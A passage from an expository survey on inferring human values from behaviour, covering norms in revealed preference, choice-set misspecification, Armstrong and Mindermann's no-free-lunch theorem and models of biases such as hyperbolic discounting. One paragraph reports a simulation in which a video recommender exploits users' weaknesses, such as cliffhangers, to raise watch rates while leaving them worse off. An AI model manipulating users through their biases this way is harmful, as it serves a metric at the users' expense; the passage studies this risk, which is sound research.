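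Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, object that the rule covers too few cases. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Under the rule she must take the orange, but politeness does not require this, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

Bossert and Suzumura's approach works for any norm. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the person may not choose from it. The guest's norm has one entry, which forbids the apple when the menu is {nothing, apple}. A ranking explains her choices if whatever she picks is at least as good as every *permitted* option. In the classical theory, it must be at least as good as every available option. When one apple remains, taking nothing is the only permitted option, so her choice doesn't show whether she likes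 apples. When two remain, she takes one although she could have taken nothing, which shows that she likes them. A single ranking with apples above nothing therefore explains both choices. Bossert and Suzumura prove which consistency conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a ranking to exist. If the list of forbidden pairs is empty, these conditions reduce to the classical ones.

So preferences can still explain the choices in Sen's example, provided someone supplies the list of forbidden choices. The theory places no limit on what the list may contain. An observer who wrote it after seeing what the person chose could forbid every option the person did not take, and any behaviour would then fit someone who was indifferent between all the options. The test is informative only if the observer fixes the norm before seeing the choices.

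Tutić (2015), in *Revealed norm obedience*, characterises the patterns of choice that a person can produce if she obeys a norm in the situations where one applies and follows her own preferences everywhere else. Baigent (2007), in *Choice, Norms and Revealed Preference*, shows that choices shaped by a norm may or may not be consistent with maximising a preference, and therefore recommends studying particular classes of norms. Consistent choices are thus no evidence that a norm is absent. A guest who never takes fruit at other people's houses, out of courtesy, satisfies every consistency condition, and an observer cannot distinguish her from someone who dislikes fruit.

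### Redescribing the options

A common reply to Sen is that taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different options. If the guest ranks "an apple, leaving one" above "nothing", and "nothing" above "the last apple", she breaks no consistency condition, because "the last apple" was never on the larger menu.

The philosopher John Broome saw a danger in this move. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice can make these circular preferences consistent by dividing "home" into two options, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home after turning down mountaineering but not after turning down Rome. But if people may divide an option whenever their choices clash, they can give every option on every menu its own description. No option then appears on two menus, so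 the consistency conditions cannot rule out any behaviour.

Broome therefore restricts redescription. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking any other apple, because it deprives somebody else, but taking an apple on a Tuesday presumably doesn't count as different from taking one on another day. Broome concludes that a theory of rational choice needs some view about which preferences are reasonable, in addition to consistency. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) disputes this. On its account, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person, and provides no test of whether the description is legitimate. The day of the week therefore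 belongs in the description if it matters to the person choosing.

An IRL system describes options by their features, which a designer has to choose before the system infers anything. Choosing them by Broome's rule requires a judgement about which reasons are good. Under the reply, the designer would need to know what matters to the person, which is what the system was meant to find out.

A weaker and more practical restriction is to require each feature to apply across many menus. If "last one" carries the same penalty for apples, biscuits and chairs, observations from a few more evenings could refute it, whereas a feature invented for a single menu cannot be tested on any other. This keeps the consistency conditions from becoming empty. However, it selects features because they predict choices, so it would also accept friendship, which predicted the clerk's decisions well.

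### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

On Bossert and Suzumura's account, the norm in effect removes the last apple from the guest's options, so an observer who does not know the norm is wrong about what she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in general in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

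The effect was tested in simulation on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set. A robot then inferred her reward by Bayesian updating on the Boltzmann model, once assuming her true set of options and once assuming a wrong one. Regret is how much less the robot achieved with the wrong set than with the true one, measured by the person's true reward. It is negative when the mistake happened to help.

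| Robot's assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases the person had only bad routes and picked the least bad. The set of routes the robot assumed she had left out the worse ones she had rejected and included better ones that she did not have. Her choice therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys.

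The figures in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pairing of true and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the harmless case in the second row more likely and the dangerous case in the last row less likely.

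That advice is less reassuring for norms. A norm changes what people do mainly when it forbids something attractive, so the best option is often the one the person could not choose, as in the last two rows. Freedman and colleagues also note that a robot that assumes too many options avoids the worst case as long as the person really had more than one, because she must then have turned down something worse. The polite guest had only one permitted option. An observer who assumes she had two, and has seen only dinners with one apple left, will infer that she chose what she preferred and so dislikes apples, when in fact she likes them. A robot can tell that its set of options is wrong when a person does something it had thought impossible, but the guest never does, so nothing will alert the observer to the mistake.

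The size of these effects in real settings is unknown, because the people were simulated and their sets of options were mostly random. In a further test with a more realistic restriction, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and its regret was 0.666.

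### Several people in one record

Datasets of human choices often combine many people, and the combined choices can look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose half the customers of a restaurant always prefer chicken to steak, the other half always prefer steak to chicken, and everyone ranks frogs' legs last. If an observer treats their orders as one person's, that person seems to prefer chicken half the time and steak the other half.

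The Boltzmann model can fit this combined record arbitrarily closely by giving chicken and steak equal rewards and frogs' legs a very low one. This implies that diners are indifferent between chicken and steak, but no customer is, so a waiter who relied on the model would bring half of them the wrong dish.

An observer who knows that the record covers many people still cannot tell whether they are consistent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024), the source of the restaurant example, describes a second population that produces the same totals. Half of its members order chicken when the choice is chicken or steak, but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu. The other half do the opposite. Half the orders are therefore for chicken and half for steak on both menus, although every member of this population breaks contraction consistency.

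| Menu | Prefers chicken | Prefers steak | Switches to steak | Switches to chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | Chicken | Steak | Steak | Chicken |
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | Steak | Steak | Steak | Steak |

The totals match exactly only when the first population is evenly split. If 51% of it prefer chicken, at least 2% of any population with the same totals must consistently prefer chicken, but the other 98% could still be switchers. Caliari and Petri also prove that whenever combined choices follow the logit model, the economists' name for the exponential choice rule, some fraction of the people, which may be small, could be maximising no preference at all. So a good Boltzmann fit to a crowd's choices does not show that its members are consistent.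 If the data record who made each choice, a single customer's orders from two menus are enough to distinguish a switcher from someone with a fixed favourite.

### Whether preferences can carry norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on problems of this kind in a broader criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. This approach models people as roughly maximising a utility function and aims to build systems that satisfy the resulting preferences, either one person's or many people's combined. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out the reasons that produced it. They also argue that current methods confuse judgements made by the standard of a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. If asked, the guest would say that taking the last apple is impolite and also that she would like it. Her choice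 to leave it shows what she decided overall, but not these two separate judgements.

They propose aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the standard of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. They present this as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for it. The proposal rightly makes the norm itself the target of alignment, but someone still has to find out what the standard permits in cases the negotiators never discussed.

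The best argument for treating norms as preferences is that norms have to be weighed against other considerations, such as hunger, and a bare list of prohibitions provides no way to do this. Bossert and Suzumura's list forbids taking the last apple outright, so if a guest who has not eaten all day may take it, someone must write a separate entry for hungry guests. A penalty covers her case without anyone having to foresee it. With the earlier numbers, an apple is worth 4 and taking the last one carries a penalty of 8. If hunger raises the value of the apple to 10, taking it has a net value of 2, and the model predicts that she takes it 88% of the time.

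The same calculation applies to a guest who has just eaten a large dinner but is very fond of apples. If an apple is worth 10 to him, the model predicts that he also takes the last one 88% of the time. The others at the table would excuse the hungry guest and think the well-fed one greedy, but the model assigns both guests the same rewards.

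## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

The Boltzmann model assumes a fixed rule for how people turn their values into choices. Without such a rule, an observer must use the same behaviour to infer both what a person values and how she errs in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can determine both.

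A shop clerk who accepts late returns from her friends may value loyalty to them, or she may value treating all customers alike but give in when a friend is at the counter. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a system built to help her should approve her friends' returns quickly if she values loyalty and remind her of the policy if she is giving in.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann call the process that turns a person's rewards into behaviour a *planner*, written p. It takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R), so it contains her rationality and all her biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The two accounts of the clerk are two compatible pairs. They differ only in how they treat friends' returns:

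| Account | Reward for granting | Reward for refusing | What the planner picks | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 1 | 0 | The higher reward | Grants |
| Giving in | 0 | 1 | The lower reward | Grants |

Many more pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour. The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

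Compatibility therefore rules out no reward function at all, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced the behaviour. This may look like a trick, because nobody believes that a clerk would act the same way whatever she valued. But the observer needs a reason to reject that planner, and the behaviour does not supply one. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing the policy π given a reward R is

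P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), a prior over the ways in which people might err, the formula has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is.

A second environment does not help here, because a person can err there too. It removed much of the ambiguity about the pedestrian's motives because the observer knew how she chose. If the clerk moves to a bookshop and favours her friends there, she may be loyal in both shops, or she may be giving in each time. The theorem holds even if the observer knows her complete policy. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can cover how she would respond to any question, reprimand or bribe, and an observer who knew all of that would learn nothing more by watching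 her.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion with what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open and explained why more accurate predictions would not solve it. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a system imitate her, but to do better than she does, the system needs a model of her mistakes that specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Engineers cannot train such a model by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model that mislabels her mistakes as values can predict her just as well.

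He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The rolling stop suggests that simple models can mislabel behaviour even in driving.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

If every reward function remains possible, a system that acts on a guess may do badly. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the gap between the best total reward available and the total the policy earns. Let M be the largest regret any policy can have under a reward function with values between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under at least one of these reward functions.

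Let R and w be the reward function and policy for which regret reaches M, so that w earns M less than the best policy under R. If the system follows some other policy, it falls short of the best policy under R by some amount. Under −R, gains become losses, so the system falls short of w by whatever it gained over w under R. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

For a single late return, suppose the right decision earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the largest possible regret is 2. A system that always grants the return risks a regret of 2, because refusing may have been right. A system that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever decision is right. No system can guarantee an expected regret below 1, even if it can predict everything the clerk does.

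The bound describes the worst case and does not imply that it is likely. It would not apply to an observer who had reason to consider most reward functions implausible. The usual reason is that some explanations are simpler than others.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, apply to learning in general. A learner needs a preference among the rules that fit its data, just as someone choosing between addition and quus does. Learners usually favour simple rules, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

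One would expect this measure to penalise a planner that ignores the clerk's values. It doesn't, because three absurd pairs, which the paper calls degenerate, are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
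| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copies her decisions, favouritism included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Reverses every decision she makes |

All three pairs reproduce her behaviour exactly. Lazzati and Metelli obtained the same reward function as the one in the greedy pair by averaging every reward that fits a perfect optimiser, so a method can produce a degenerate answer unintentionally.

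The proof that these pairs are nearly as simple as possible has four steps:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R), and let L be the length of the shortest program that writes it out.
2. Add a short instruction that applies p to R. The program now produces π.
3. Add another short instruction that builds a degenerate pair from π, for example "ignore the reward and return π", together with a reward of zero.
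4. The degenerate pair therefore has a program of length at most L + c, where c is the length of the added instructions.

c does not depend on how complicated the clerk is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if c is small in it. In most ordinary languages, the added instructions would take only a few lines.

A similar construction reverses any reward function. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel, and it adds only two minus signs to the program. So if (p, R) is the correct account of the clerk, (−p, −R) is a false account of almost the same length. In the false account, she hates everything she actually values and is systematically bad at avoiding it. A system that maximised −R would work against everything she values.

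### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

The four-step proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of the clerk, is any further from it. Perhaps the shortest program for her behaviour stores her real values and biases and combines them. Every degenerate pair would then have to contain that program and add a little to it, so a strict preference for the shortest pair would select the sensible one.

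Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum, which they label a conjecture. They support it with mostly qualitative arguments, because defining "sensible" precisely would already largely solve the problem.

The argument begins with how much a sensible pair has to specify. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair implies the size of this effect for each person and product. The degenerate pairs imply either that nobody is ever biased or that everybody is always as biased as possible.

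The paper also cites evidence that the choice of pair depends on who makes it. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without agreeing on one.

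Anchoring shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and someone might find a way to extract the details of a bias from it. Disagreement bears more directly on the conjecture, because if two people with the same complete record of the clerk settle on different pairs, at least one of them has used information that is not in the record. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, since there might still be an undiscovered short program that picks out the right pair.

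The sign-reversed twin causes trouble even if the conjecture is false. A system that learns values discards the planner and maximises the reward, so the minus sign in the planner no longer cancels the one in the reward. A similar reversal in physics would leave predictions correct, and nobody thinks it should stop physicists from preferring simple theories. A physicist could reverse a sign in the laws of nature and another in the starting conditions, and the two would cancel because she would always use both together. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong draws a related contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating things as if they had beliefs and desires in order to predict them. Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and a prediction can be right even when the preference behind it is wrong.

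The twin is slightly longer, so a strict preference for simplicity would make it less likely. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But which explanation is longer depends on the programming language, and no observation of the clerk could correct a bad choice of language. The greedy planner is shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for finding the highest value, while the anti-greedy planner is shorter in one with an instruction for finding the lowest, which would suit an engineer used to minimising costs.

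Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in some contrived languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as the single character 0. But designing that language requires already knowing the sensible pair.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length penalises the greedy pair, which may have to run the whole policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as one that treats a clerk as indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the afternoons.

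### How people manage it

People often agree about which of one another's actions reflect values and which are mistakes. Almost everyone who hears about the social security numbers regards the effect as a bias, not as a preference for paying prices close to numbers one has just heard. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as the paper calls them, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct.

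Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes the result as relevant, but not a form of radical scepticism. Observers can know what others value, but only with premises that behaviour does not supply. People rarely notice these premises because applying them takes no effort. Social skills likewise seem simple to those who have them but are very hard to write as a program.

People agree about anchoring, but not about every case. Some would call the clerk's favouritism a weakness, and others would think less of her if she refused a friend. Shared assumptions are therefore least useful where people disagree about the norm.

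### Asking her and looking inside

Asking the clerk cannot settle whether she favoured her friends by mistake, because her answer is also behaviour. What she would say is already part of her policy, so the theorem covers it. A clerk who values loyalty and also wants to seem fair would express the same regret as one who had made a mistake. In *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong considers training a system on examples of lies and half-truths so that it could discount them. However, somebody would have to label the examples, and the labels would be human statements open to the same doubt.

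An observer can still learn a great deal from people's stated regrets by assuming they are usually sincere. But this assumption is normative, and a few clerks will violate it.

A person's internal reasoning contains information that their policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because the cards favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, but they give her exactly opposite rewards.

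Suppose Alice runs on a program that someone can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone reading the program could tell the two motives apart, but only by trusting that a variable named "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests, and a brain has no such labels. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help in practice, but interpreting her play would again require assumptions about how people behave.

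Even a complete description of an agent's algorithm may not determine its values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to keep pressing a first button until an outsider presses a switch, then a second button, changing buttons each time the switch is pressed. If the agent values pressing the first button, the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. If it values pressing the second, the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. If the switch changes which button gives it pleasure, the agent is fully rational throughout. All three accounts fit the same algorithm, and the agent has no further internal detail that could decide between them.

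### Assumptions that might do the work

Armstrong proposes starting from how people already distinguish values from mistakes. He imagines three versions of an experiment on how much people will pay for something. In the first, they hear a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller does the same and the organisers broadcast the exchange to the world. Even if offers shifted by the same amount in all three, Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, the response to public insults perfectly rational, and the response to private insults something in between.

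He attributes the difference to the emotions and narratives people use to describe themselves. These contain a few rich motives, such as shame, joy or honour, and people dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. Being insulted engages one of those motives, while hearing a random number does not. He therefore suggests that developers train a system to recognise the main emotions and narratives before letting it interpret what people say about their values.

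The experiment is imaginary, and Armstrong admits that the proposal is vague and that different cultures would fill it in differently. A reader's comment on the post shows why some such account is needed. Economists often argue that a preference is irrational because it would lead someone to pay repeatedly to end up where she started. But if she enjoyed making those choices, she would be spending her money well. As Broome argued, consistency alone does not settle which preferences are reasonable.

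Under Armstrong's assumption, the clerk's favouritism fairly clearly counts as a value, because friendship is among the richest motives people have. The observer can then infer what she wants, but not whether her colleagues would regard acting on it as an exception or a violation.

Nobody could write out every assumption of this kind. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples that people would rarely think to state, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Other assumptions rank motives, for instance by putting moral values above matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system cannot learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone and needs at least some examples that people have labelled.

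How many labelled examples the system needs is an open question. In his 2020 post, Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a handful would be enough. Once the system had a roughly correct concept of a preference, it could use psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about one another. In the pessimistic case, values share no features that a few examples could reveal, and neither do biases. Anchoring, for example, works much like a taste for something and has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The system would then sort the labelled examples correctly but misclassify others, and it would treat everything people have written as more behaviour to predict.

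A different kind of assumption concerns how values relate to one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people have values they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things that almost everyone values, such as health. More generally, the value of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about.

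Suppose catching the flu is worth −10 to someone, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The lower risk is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her. If she dislikes the injection by 0.5, being vaccinated is worth 1.0 overall. A standard reward function could record that she values being vaccinated, but not that her reason is to avoid the flu. An observer with only that record could not predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if it stopped working.

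Reasons of this kind would help with the unstated rule about faulty goods. If the clerk takes them back because customers should not pay for the shop's mistakes, she will probably also accept a parcel that the shop's courier delivered a month late. If she takes them back because the manufacturer refunds the shop, she probably won't. De Font-Reaulx argues for the approach but does not test it. The approach also assumes that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly, which is again a premise about the planner. He leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, for example when someone smokes only because she thinks smoking is harmless.

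An observer cannot simply infer those beliefs from behaviour either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent always picks the best option according to its own model of the world, and that an observer knows what it is trying to achieve. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how its patients fare under each. The observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. The researchers construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The system's best choice depends on which model it holds, and the observer cannot tell which from its past choices. Behaviour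 does narrow the possibilities, and in other cases the researchers can prove that the agent will avoid a particular option, but only by assuming that it makes no mistakes.

Learning people's biases also carries a risk that learning their values directly does not. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a thousand and earns a reward when the user watches to the end. Five features that matched the user's preferences and five that exploited her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers, affected whether she finished a video. A system that knew both sets of features got users to finish 77% of its videos, but left them on average about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. When a system always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but were about 3 points better off. The sizes of these effects follow from the numbers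 used in the simulation, but the results show how a system can use knowledge of the planner to pursue a goal that differs from the user's.

### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer who has only watched someone knows part of her policy, and could learn more by changing her situation. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out what such changes can achieve in a simple setting. A user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. She learns from the results, and chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability she currently assigns to its being the best. An observer sees her choices but not the results, and wants to know whether she perceives the results correctly.

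The simpler of the two biases they study is a fixed misperception. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, whatever she expected. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to her to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

When u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, options that succeed 30% and 70% of the time seem to a biased user to succeed 41% and 69% of the time. An unbiased user who started with the same beliefs, and whose options actually succeeded 41% and 69% of the time, would choose in exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can tell the two users apart. In their simulations, every method they tried classified users no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003.

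The other bias is confirmation bias, which Biechy and colleagues model as a tendency to overlook failures of an option one already believes in. A user with this bias may settle on an inferior option and never leave it. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. The observer can expose the bias by making an option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user soon abandons the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures is enough to identify the bias with any desired reliability if the user believes in the option strongly enough at the start.

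| | Fixed misperception | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Cannot reveal the bias | Not known |
| Forcing failures | Reveals nothing if the user never mistakes a failure for a success; otherwise not known | Reveals the bias after finitely many rounds |

Their formula guaranteed an answer within 260 rounds in one simulated case, but far fewer were needed. When the observer could also dictate which option the user chose, 16 rounds were enough to classify at least 95% of users correctly, assuming both kinds are equally common. When the observer let users choose and intervened only when they picked the option in question, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had about 10 forced failures instead of 16. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes outside such a model. They tested the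 method only on simulated users.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem holds even if the observer knows how the person would respond to every intervention. Intervention works in the simulation because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants successes, that she learns in a particular way, and that her bias, if she has one, takes a known form. Ignoring failures counts as a mistake only because they assume she wants successes.

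A shop could run an honest version of the test on the clerk. Suppose she says she accepts late returns from her friends because they become loyal customers. The manager shows her sales figures in which her friends buy no more than other customers. If she then stops accepting their late returns, she probably gave her real reason. If she continues, she may still believe they are loyal customers despite the evidence, or she may never have cared about the sales.

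## Modelling people's biases

An observer who specifies in advance how people go wrong can infer both their values and their mistakes from the same record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this specification cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, but psychologists and economists have described many human biases in detail. The observer applies IRL as usual, except that they assume a planner that makes particular mistakes rather than one that chooses well apart from random noise.

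### Giving in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a planner for people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs. They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures her impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow and still prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55 to her now. Seen from a month away, the larger sum is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.44 and the smaller one 100/31 ≈ $3.23, so she plans to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. Someone who discounts by a constant factor γ never changes her mind like this, because one more day of waiting always costs her the same proportion.

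Her choices also depend on whether she foresees her change of mind. A *naive* planner assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner knows that a temptation will appeal to her more when it is close. In the equations, the naive planner keeps counting the delay from today when she imagines a later choice, while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero at the time of that choice.

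In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead, even though another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point. An efficient planner would have continued to the café or gone to the closer branch, but a naive planner who prefers the café would do what Alice did.

An invented example shows how much we can infer from Alice's walk. Suppose k = 1 and doughnuts are worth 6 to her. She starts five steps from the nearer branch, six from the other and nine from the café. If the café is worth 14, its discounted value at the start is 14/10 = 1.4, compared with 6/6 = 1 for the nearer branch, so she heads for the café. When she passes the second branch, the doughnuts are one step away and the café is four. Their discounted values are now 6/2 = 3 and 14/5 = 2.8, so she stops for doughnuts.

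An observer who knew everything except the value of the café could infer its range from what Alice did. Ignoring noise, the café must be worth more than 10, or Alice would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and less than 15, or she would have walked on. Any value in that range means she values the café well above the doughnuts she ate.

Beth has the same values but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second branch. If the detour makes the walk eleven steps, the café is still worth 14/12 ≈ 1.17 at the outset, more than the nearer doughnuts. A Boltzmann model can explain the extra steps only as noise or a liking for long walks.

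The conclusion that Alice "really" prefers the café depends on a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted value as her preference and the discounting as her bias. Someone else might say that Alice found out what she wanted when she smelled the doughnuts.

A person's bias can even reveal a value that rational behaviour would hide, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person choosing where to walk near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever she values, so her choice gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one she thinks is larger.

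### Do people reason this way?

Beth may also have taken the detour to eat at a noodle shop on the longer route and, if it was closed, settled for the café. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a person by her values, her beliefs about which places are open, her type (naive, sophisticated or free of temptation), her impatience k and the noise in her choices. They give every setting within fixed limits equal prior probability and use Bayes' theorem to find which combinations best explain the walk.

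They then compared the results with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier trips on which the same walker had gone to the café. The participants knew that the walker had accurate information, and rated four explanations on a three-point scale. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for doughnuts or long walks.

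In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks and wrote their own explanations, without seeing earlier trips or being told that the walker was well informed. Most mentioned something the model could represent, and the three most likely explanations for each walk were the same for people and the model. False beliefs and plain preferences did better than temptation this time. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of values that temptation requires. In the worked example, only a café worth between 10 and 15 produces Alice's walk. An observer who had thought every value from 0 to 50 equally likely would have to rule out nine tenths of them, whereas "she likes the second branch better" fits a much wider range.

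The third experiment is the most relevant to inferring values, but its result is the weakest. Fifty people saw three trips by one walker, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%, so they may have been evenly split. The result is still evidence against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, because under that rule nearly everyone should have said doughnuts.

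Alice and Beth are fictional, so there were no true preferences to check against. The experiments show that the model makes some of the same assumptions about temptation as people do, which is useful if those assumptions are sound. Evans and colleagues describe finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a wrong entry can badly distort the inferred values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner as well as the reward. They represented the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the usual calculation of long-run values. One can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces a person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

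With no further assumptions the problem is insoluble, so Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. To this they added one of two further assumptions:

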